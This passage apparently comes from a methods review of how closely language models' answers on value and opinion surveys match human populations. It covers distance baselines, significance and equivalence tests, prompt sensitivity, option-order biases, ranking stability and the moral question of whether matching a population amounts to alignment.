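### How far apart human groups are

Comparing a model with random answers doesn't show whether it is closer to a population than other people are. Santurkar and colleagues dealt with this by comparing models' distances from the American public with the distance between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

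Another human yardstick is how far a country's own answers move over time. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) paired each country's answers to a question in an older survey with its answers to the same question in a newer one. It grouped the 10,360 pairs, from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, by normalised Wasserstein distance.

| Change in a country's answers | Distance | Share of pairs |
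|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.03 or less | 25% |
| Moderate | Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 53% |
| Strong | From 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 18% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 4% |

The share of Bangladeshis who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018, and the whole distribution of answers moved by about 0.25. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's study, the Polish model Bielik is roughly that far from Slovaks on the importance of God. All nine of the study's average distances, from 0.173 to 0.436, would count as strong or very strong changes if they had happened within one country.

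The cut-offs are conventions, and the lowest is close to sampling noise because some surveys had only about 500 respondents. The number of years between surveys also varies. Even so, "further from Slovaks than most countries are from their own past" is much easier to understand than "a distance of 0.249".

The year of the survey can also affect which model looks closest. Saha and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict countries' answers without naming a year. The newest survey was the best match in only 46 to 48 percent of cases. A gap between a model and a recent survey may therefore be partly due to the model's outdated information about the country.

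### Replacing the distance with a test

In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) object that researchers choose distance measures arbitrarily and have no objective cut-off for calling a distance large. They propose testing whether the model's and the people's answers could have come from the same distribution.

Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question, and a model answers yes in 42 of 100 runs. If both had the same distribution, the best estimate of the share answering yes would be the combined one, 51 percent, so we would expect 51 yes answers from each. The test statistic is

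sum of (observed number − expected number)² / expected number

over both groups and both answers, which gives about 6.5. The researcher then puts all 200 answers together, divides them at random into two groups of 100, and recalculates the statistic. After many repetitions, the share of random divisions with a statistic at least as large as the real one is the p-value. Here it is below 2 percent, so the test rejects the idea that the two distributions are the same.

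Hong and colleagues applied this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 498 of the most contested questions in OpinionQA. They told the model to answer as a member of various demographic groups. For every group, its answers differed significantly from people's on at least 75 percent of the questions. People over 65 and widowed people had stood out as poorly represented in OpinionQA's original distances, but the test suggests that the model represented every group poorly.

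The test avoids the need for a cut-off on the distance, but its verdict depends heavily on sample size. Hong and colleagues' second statistic, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two groups' cumulative shares of answers. With n₁ people and n₂ model answers, a gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds about

1.36 × √((n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂))

| People | Model answers | Smallest significant gap |
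|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.009 |

A model could be 19 percentage points off and still pass in the first row, while a difference of one point would count as misalignment in the last. A researcher who wants a model to pass can therefore collect fewer answers from it.

The null hypothesis is also rarely plausible. Nobody expects a model to have exactly the same distribution of answers as Americans over 65, so a rejection mainly shows that the sample was large enough. The choice of statistic is still arbitrary, as the choice of distance was.

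An equivalence test would be more useful. The researcher decides in advance what distance is small enough to ignore, such as the typical distance between two neighbouring countries. The model counts as close only if the whole confidence interval for its distance lies below that limit. A larger sample then makes it easier, not harder, to show that a model is close.

### The profile that most people share

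As the European averages showed, a model that reproduces only what most people value can still correlate well with a particular population. The same problem arises outside Europe, because people in most countries put benevolence at or near the top of their values and power at the bottom, as Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001.

The psychologist Michael Furr addressed the same problem in personality research in 2008. His framework separates the overall similarity of two profiles from their distinctive similarity, which is their correlation after subtracting the average profile from each. It also treats normativeness, a profile's similarity to the average, separately.

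In the next example, one model and two groups have the following value profiles.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Model | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Group A | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Group B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The model is closer to group A by overall correlation, but closer to group B once the human average is subtracted. The overall correlation is 0.74 with A and 0.52 with B, and after the subtraction it is −1 with A and 0.45 with B. The correlation with A turns negative because the model cares more about self-direction and less about tradition than the human average, while A does the reverse.

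A correlation depends on the sum of the products of two profiles' deviations from their own means. This sum splits into four parts, where n stands for the deviations in the human average and m and g for the ways in which the model and the group depart from that average:

total = n·n + n·m + n·g + m·g

n·m means multiplying the two entries for each value and adding up the results. All the profiles have a mean of 4. For group A, the total is 6 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 5.5. The shared profile contributes 6, more than the whole total. Only the last term reflects whether the model and the group depart from the average in the same way, and it is negative. For group B, the total is 6 + 1 − 5 + 2 = 4. B's overall correlation is lower mainly because B itself is unconventional.

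Subtracting the human average from each profile doesn't change the Euclidean distances between profiles, because the average cancels when we subtract one profile from another. The model is still 2.12 from A and 2.83 from B. We can instead use the human average as a baseline. The average is 0.71 from A and 3.16 from B, so a model that gave the average human answers would be much closer to A than this model is, but slightly further from B. Comparing the model with this baseline is a stricter test than comparing it with random answers.

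Distinctive similarity can also mislead. Group A differs from the average by only half a point on two values, but a correlation of −1 makes this look like total opposition. When a group is nearly average, subtracting the average may leave mostly sampling noise. The result also depends on whose average the researcher uses, since a profile that is distinctive among Europeans may be ordinary worldwide. The plain distance better indicates how much A's members would disagree with the model.

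### How much the settings matter

A researcher also has to choose how to prompt the model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter, using 85 people who had completed two short psychological scales. One scale has six items and measures belief in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve. The other compares people's gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

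Cummins had language models simulate the same 85 people under 252 combinations of settings. The settings were the model (one of nine, including GPT-5 mini), its temperature or reasoning effort, how much information it was given about each person, and whether it was given the items together or separately.

| Normalised Wasserstein distance | Just world | Gut feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the human sample, average | 0.05 | 0.03 |
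| Two halves of the human sample, 95% range | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Simulated and real people, average over settings | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Simulated and real people, middle 95% of settings | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Depending on which defensible settings they chose, a researcher could have reported a distance on the just world scale as small as one between two groups of real people, or one seven times as large as the split-half average. Raw distances are also hard to compare across scales. The average of 0.07 on the second scale is much smaller than the 0.19 on the first, but it is still more than twice the split-half baseline.

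Settings that worked well for one scale did not reliably work for the other. The correlation between the distances on the two scales was only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. A researcher therefore can't safely assume that the best settings for one questionnaire are also best for another.

The correlation between the scales varied even more. It was 0.26 among real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. With one set of prompts, the correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

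Cummins then compared how well 252 simulations and one half of the human sample predicted the correlation in the other half. On average, only 45 percent of the simulations did better than the human half, but at least one did better in 99.7 percent of random splits. With that many attempts, one is almost bound to look better than real people, so a study that reports only its best prompt may owe its result to the same kind of luck.

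The range from 0.04 to 0.36 probably overstates the problem for a study of one model, because the model was one of the settings that varied. Differences between GPT-5 mini and Llama are not a source of error when measuring how close GPT-5 mini is to a population. Temperature, prompt format and the grouping of questions are still sources of error, so the safest course is to report the distance for every reasonable combination of them.

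### Random answers and repeated answers

Some models appear closest to a group only because of how that group's answers are spread out. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) first raised this warning in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They tested 43 models, up to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which covers facts such as sex, income and health insurance. Many of the models assigned higher probability to whichever option was labelled "A".

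To remove this bias, they averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Models without instruction tuning then gave almost uniformly random answers. Tuned models' answers varied more, but were still closer to random answers than to those of the American population. Even GPT-4, whose answers were closest to people's, was closer to the census than to random answers on only six of the 25 questions.

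Near-random answers will seem to match whichever group is most evenly divided. In this example, the numbers are distances on a yes-or-no question.

| | Group X (55% yes) | Group Y (80% yes) | Group Z (20% yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that says yes 52% of the time | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Model that always says yes | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The first model appears to represent group X but may be ignoring the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the questions behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. People over 65 gave the least evenly spread answers of any age group, as did widowed people among marital statuses, and OpinionQA's models had matched both groups poorly. People on low incomes gave the most evenly spread answers of any income group, and the untuned models had matched them well. How well the models matched each group may therefore depend more on the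 group than on the model.

Newer models more often have the opposite problem, like the second model in the table. *SocioBench* (2025) compared four models with real respondents on ten questions about family and health. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o concentrated their answers on the popular options more than people did, while Qwen3 32B spread them more evenly. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning had a similar effect across 13 pairs of models. It improved predictions by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided.

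Hong and colleagues' results fit this too. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst on the questions that divide people most, where a near-random model should do best. Different methods may explain part of the contrast with the 2023 study, since Hong and colleagues told the model whom to imitate and counted its answers instead of reading its probabilities.

A model that gives one answer nearly every time looks closest to groups in which most people give that answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggested that this was why some models seemed close to China. Researchers can check for misleading closeness like this by calculating each group's distance from random answers and from the single most popular answer overall. If either set of distances ranks the groups in the same order as their distances from the model, that order is weak evidence about whose values the model shares. Wightman and colleagues used a third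 version of this check, an artificial model that always chooses the middle of the scale.

### Rankings that hold while scores move

If scores depend so much on method, the ranking of the models may be more reliable. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GYROval* on 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and several Russian systems. They wrote 224 short scenarios based on Inglehart and Welzel's work, each with two legitimate actions to choose from. Half set secular values against sacred ones, and half set emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality, against obedience. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it chooses the secular or emancipative action.

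The scenarios cover seven topics and four roles for the model: giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf and judging someone else's behaviour. Eleven models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

The models' average score was 0.57 when they acted as agents and 0.80 when they judged others, a difference of more than a fifth of the scale. The average also ranged from 0.55 for scientific topics to 0.76 for family topics. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios.

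The order of the models was more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between the orders produced by different roles, topics, languages or temperatures. The figures in brackets are the highest correlations that could be expected if the models' true order never changed. They are below 1 for roles and topics because each role or topic has its own small set of scenarios.

| What changed | Emancipative values | Secular values |
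|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |
| Topic | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Language | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |

Didenko and colleagues compared these results with 20,000 sets of random rankings. In every case, the real rankings agreed with each other more closely than 95 percent of the random sets did. But that is a weak test, and a correlation of 0.35 between roles indicates little stability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. On emancipative values, T-lite, a small Russian model, ranked 19th in one role and fourth in another.

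Some of the stability may come from the order of the options rather than from values. Each scenario always presented its two actions in the same order, and the secular or emancipative one came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that simply preferred the second option would look secular and emancipative in every role, topic and language, so its rank would stay the same whatever its values. Williams and colleagues found that Phi-3 Mini favoured later options whichever group it was imitating. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no large effect of order, but they kept no record of which models they tested or how many scenarios they used. Running the scenarios again with the options reversed would show whether order explains any of the stability.

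No people have answered the scenarios, so the scores can show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more emancipative than GPT-5 on this test, but not which model is closer to Germans or Egyptians. Even if the models' order is stable, which one is closer to a population depends on that population's score. If two models score 0.6 and 0.8, the first is closer to a population that scores 0.65, and the second is closer to one that scores 0.75.

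Rankings are also less stable when the answer format changes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared three small models with Americans on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender. Mistral 7B was the closest to people when the models chose from the original options, and the furthest when they rated their agreement with each option separately. Gemma 3 12B went from furthest to closest. Part of the change comes from turning ratings back into shares of answers, which tends to make the shares more even. Larger models might be more consistent. Still, GYROval's rankings come from a single format, and these reversals are a reason not to assume that the rankings would hold in another.

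### Which comparisons are safer

Comparing two distances is more reliable than interpreting either one alone when the same error affects both. Suppose a model rarely uses the ends of the scale, and this adds 0.05 to its distance from every country. Each distance is then 0.05 too large, but the order of the countries and the differences between their distances are still correct. This may be why Elle and Wightman and colleagues found that differences between groups of people were more stable than models' overall scores.

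The errors don't cancel if they depend on the group. For example, avoiding the ends of the scale lowers a model's measured similarity to a country with strong opinions more than its similarity to a moderate one. The claim that a model is closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians is therefore fairly safe if the difference between the two distances is well above the split-half baseline, holds across reasonable prompts, and isn't just a result of how spread out each country's answers are.

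Comparing two models' distances from a reference value system requires more care, because each model has its own response biases. Both should answer the same questions in the same format, with the options in both orders. If the difference between their distances is smaller than the change in either distance from one reasonable prompt to another, the study hasn't shown which model is closer. In a long ranking, claims about the top and bottom are usually safer than claims about neighbours in the middle.

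The claim that a model is close to a population is hardest to support when it names no alternative. The researcher then needs a distance between human populations for comparison, such as the distance from that population to a neighbouring country or to the same country twenty years earlier, and should choose it before seeing the result.

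## Whether closeness to a population is alignment

A model can be closer to a population than a neighbouring country is and still not be aligned, in the usual sense of acting in accordance with human values. Researchers often use the same word for both. Santurkar and colleagues call their similarity score a measure of alignment, although they warn that matching some groups would be undesirable, for instance if it meant matching racist views. To conclude from a small distance that a model is aligned, we need four premises:

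1. The survey captures what the population values.
2. The model's answers reflect what guides its behaviour.
3. The distance weights differences according to how much they matter.
4. The population's values are the ones the model ought to follow.

Translations and answering habits distort human scores, models' questionnaire answers often predict their behaviour poorly, and every distance measure depends on a choice of weights. Better surveys, better tests and explicit weights could reduce these problems. But no measurement could establish that a model ought to follow a population's values, because that is a moral claim.

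### Sharing values and serving them

A model might follow people's values by having the same values itself, or by helping people act on theirs. These two approaches differ when a value concerns oneself. For example, someone who rates power highly wants to be wealthy. A model that shared this value would want wealth for itself, which wouldn't help that person. Similarly, two colleagues who want the same promotion are in conflict because their values are identical.

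Closeness isn't necessary for alignment either. Levine (2026) points out in *Measuring AI Values* that babies thrive without any control over adults because adults value babies' welfare. Good parents don't share a baby's priorities, so any measure of distance between value profiles would put parent and baby far apart.

There is some evidence on what people want from models, as opposed to what they value themselves. In the ValueCompass study, for example, many people considered wealth irrelevant to an AI assistant. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. These rules emphasised objectivity and impartiality more than Anthropic's own rules did. A chatbot that impartially set out all sides of a dispute would do what these people asked, but its answers could be far from their opinions.

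### The case for following a population

One argument for the moral premise is about legitimacy. A model that advises millions of people affects how they live together, so they should have a say in its values. A survey is a crude way to give them that say, but it includes people who would never write to an AI company. It also gives groups whose views models represent badly, such as the over-65s in OpinionQA, a measurement to cite when they complain.

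A population's values can also be a check on the people who build the model. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, its researchers acknowledged that they were aligning it to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these papers, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 percent did not refer to any specific group whose values a model should follow. A study that measures the distance to a named population at least makes clear whose values it uses, so critics can object to the choice.

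The audit's exact percentages call for some caution. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers citing four influential works on training models with human feedback. Such training relies on preferences by design, so papers in a broader sample would probably use them less. Deciding whether a paper defines values also took some judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed 75 percent of the time, but they would have agreed 67 percent of the time if each had chosen 79 percent of the papers at random and answered "no" for those.

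### The case against

Majorities can be wrong. Gallup found that only 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, compared with 94 percent in 2021. A model that matched the population in 1958 would have opposed such marriages. Opinion doesn't always improve with time. Bangladeshis became more tolerant of army rule between 1996 and 2018, and a model that kept matching their views would have become more tolerant of it too.

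People may also be mistaken about what is good for them. The Technical University of Munich's ethics institute, IEAI (2026), distinguishes people's actual preferences from the ones they would have if they were rational and informed, but a survey records only the actual ones.

Surveys also leave out everyone who can't answer them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that a model guided by principles could take account of animals, the natural world and people not yet born. A model that matches a population gives their interests only as much weight as the respondents do.

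Even if everyone's views are reasonable, the combination of the most popular answers may not be. Suppose a country can afford any two of the following policies but not all three, and three citizens each support a combination it can afford.

| | More public spending | Lower taxes | A balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second citizen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third citizen | No | Yes | Yes |
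| Most popular answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that must give one fixed answer to each question is closest to this population when it answers yes to all three. But that combination is impossible, and no citizen supports it.

It is also unclear which population a model should match when people in many countries use it. If 80 percent of one country and 30 percent of another support a policy, the two countries are 0.5 apart. By the detour rule, the model's distances from the two must add up to at least 0.5, so it is at least 0.25 from one of them. Training cannot remove this gap as long as the model gives everyone the same answers.

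Finally, people may want an adviser whose values differ from their own. Someone who spends freely may want a financial adviser who cares more about security than they do, and a patient who hates bad news may still want an honest doctor.

Defenders of the moral premise can reply that if a model doesn't follow the population, someone else, usually the developer, has to choose its values. Although the objections show that a population can be wrong, they don't show that the developer is more likely to be right. This reply seems strong for questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody's basic rights are at stake, such as how much a city should spend on parks. It is much weaker for interracial marriage, where the people affected have a claim that doesn't depend on how many others agree.

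### Three kinds of pluralism

In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model could respect the variety of people's values, each of which requires a different measure.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable views | The reasonable views it leaves out and the unreasonable ones it includes |
| Steerable | Adopts a particular view on request | Distance from that view after the request |
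| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population does | Wasserstein distance for ordered answers, Jensen-Shannon for unordered ones |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate. Suppose 70 percent of a population think the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die. An Overton model explains the arguments on both sides. A steerable model can answer as a Catholic or a secular liberal would, if the user asks. A distributional model says yes in 70 percent of conversations and no in the rest.

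The usual distances from a population therefore fit only the distributional kind, which is little help to a patient who wants advice. If we count an Overton model's equal space for both sides as half yes and half no, the model is 0.2 from the population even though it has done what it should.

None of the distances between distributions measures Overton pluralism, because the share of people who hold a view doesn't determine whether the view is reasonable. A view held by 3 percent may deserve a place even when one held by 60 percent does not. Leaving out a reasonable view and including an unreasonable one are different errors and need separate counts. Someone also has to decide in advance which views are reasonable, which is again a moral judgement.

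Any of the profile or distribution distances can be used for steerable pluralism, but the target changes with each request. The model's distance from the population when nobody has asked it to adopt a view doesn't matter here. An average over requests could hide a group that the model imitates badly, so researchers should also report the largest distance. Small distances aren't always desirable, since a fully steerable model would also adopt a cruel view on request.

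### Paradigm cases as the target

Instead of matching a population's opinions on everything, a model could be compared with the cases people find clearest. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions in a space where similar things are close together. On a map of colours, for example, ice blue is near light blue and far from mahogany. The philosopher Martin Peterson applied this idea to moral principles in 2017, and the two later proposed using such spaces to measure the alignment of AI systems. The space takes four steps to build:

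1. Choose paradigm cases, in which there is almost no doubt about what people ought to do and why.
2. Link each case to the principle that best explains it. For technology, Peterson uses five principles: weighing costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness.
3. Ask people how morally similar different cases are, and turn their ratings into a map with multidimensional scaling.
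4. Assign every point on the map to its nearest paradigm case, whose principle then applies there.

Suppose the paradigm case for autonomy is at (0, 0) and the one for precaution is at (4, 0). People's ratings place a new case, a hospital that wants to track its patients' movements, at (1, 1). This is 1.4 from the autonomy case and 3.2 from the precaution case, so autonomy applies. If a model's similarity ratings place the hospital at (3, 1), its placement is 2 away from people's and it would apply precaution instead. If they place it at (1, 3), the distance is also 2, but the model would still apply autonomy. A researcher should therefore report how often the model applies a different principle than people do, as well as the average distance.

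Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected that people may judge moral similarity by different criteria. One person might compare how catastrophic the consequences could be, while another compares how fair they are. Averaging their ratings would then combine answers to different questions.

Steven Verheyen and Peterson tested this on engineering students, who rated all 45 pairs of ten cases. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.99, and the two cases chosen to represent each principle were close together on the map. These results show that the averages are not just noise, but they only partly answer the objection. If half the students had judged by consequences and half by fairness, a second sample with the same split would have produced the same averages. The students were all taking an engineering ethics course at one American university, so they may have agreed more than the public would.

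Using paradigm cases relies less on a population's moral judgment than a full survey does, because people have to be right only about the cases they find clearest. But they can be wrong about those too. In 1958 many Americans might have offered a ban on interracial marriage as a paradigm case. According to Texas A&M University (2025), Peterson is working on a "scorecard" to compare how well different AI systems align with moral values. Its results will depend on who chooses the cases.

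### A written set of values as the target

Researchers can write down the values they want instead of using a population. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) calls such a document a constitution and uses language models to judge how well other models live up to it. Two models answer the same question without seeing the constitution. A third reads both answers, without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the one that fits the constitution better. It judges each pair in both orders, and the result counts as a tie if it picks a different answer when the order changes.

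From these verdicts, a version of the Bradley-Terry model estimates T(i, j), the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all. Each model's score t is then an average of the judges' verdicts, in which a judge counts for more if its own score is higher:

t(j) = sum over all judges i of t(i) × T(i, j)

Only one set of scores that add up to 1 satisfies the definition, even though it looks circular. Suppose model A picks its own answer 80 percent of the time, and model B picks A's answer 40 percent of the time. A simple average would give A a score of 0.6. Weighting each model's picks by its own score gives A 2/3, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

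The weighting assumes that models that follow a constitution better are also better judges of it. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true for kindness but may not be for plain speaking.

One study ranked eight models on constitutions for kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, using about 1,000 questions from Reddit. The wording of a constitution had little effect on the scores. When five models each wrote a constitution from the same ten conservative principles, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 Elo points across the five versions. On kindness, human judges differed from the AI judges about as much as they differed from one another. The models' ratings of themselves were much less informative. Grok 4 came sixth for kindness but gave itself a perfect score, while Claude 4 Sonnet came third and gave itself the lowest score of the eight.

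As a further check, 15 models judged one another's answers to graduate-level science questions without an answer key. The resulting ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. This is good evidence that the method can combine imperfect judgements, but science questions have right answers, which capable models are more likely to recognise. If all the models shared a mistaken idea of kindness, their consensus would be mistaken too.

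EigenBench also can't measure how close any model is to the constitution. The scores always add up to 1, so they could stay the same if every model became crueler by the same amount. Levine, who helped develop the method, has since used it to rank 37 models for kindness, but even the top model in this larger ranking might not be very kind.

A constitution can protect minorities, animals and future generations whatever the public thinks of them. But EigenBench accepts any constitution, including an unjust one, so using one as the standard for alignment still assumes that the model ought to follow it. Whoever writes the constitution therefore needs some claim to legitimacy, which was the original appeal of using a population as the standard.

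### One question in a hundred

Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions and a model matches the population exactly on 99 of them. The last question is whether members of a religious minority should be allowed to vote. Ninety percent of the population says yes, but the model always says no.

The model's distance from the population is 0.9 on that question and 0 on the others, so the average is 0.009. That is less than the split-half baseline of about 0.02 for a sample of 1,000 people. When a score weights all questions equally, as OpinionQA's does, one question in 100 can change it by at most 0.01. With OpinionQA's 1,498 questions, the limit is below 0.001.

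Now suppose that in another country 90 percent say no and the model always says yes. The distance is again 0.009. The first model would deny people a basic right that most of their fellow citizens support, whereas the second would defend such a right against the majority. Any symmetric distance from the population is the same in both cases.

Giving the question more weight makes the first model's error visible, but it penalises the second model just as heavily for being right. If the question counts as much as the other 99 together, both distances rise to 0.45.

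To separate the two models, we have to replace the population's answer to this question with a fixed standard that everyone may vote. The first model is then as far from the standard as possible, and the second meets it. The standard should also be a separate pass-or-fail requirement. If it were one term in an average, a model could make up for denying the vote by matching the public on parks and parking. EigenBench's scores have the same weakness because they average over many scenarios, so a model that fits a constitution well in most of them can still score highly if it violates a basic right in a few.

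Good overall agreement can also hide many smaller differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models' predictions compared with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations, ranging from moral to immoral. The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Researchers therefore need to look at individual answers even if no single question stands out.

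The most defensible target for a widely used model seems to be a population's values on most questions and a short list of rights for the rest. Many democracies have a similar arrangement, in which majorities decide most questions but a constitution stops them from taking away a minority's vote. Voting rights are easy to write into such a list, but abortion is much harder because each side believes the other would violate a basic right, so any answer would take a side.
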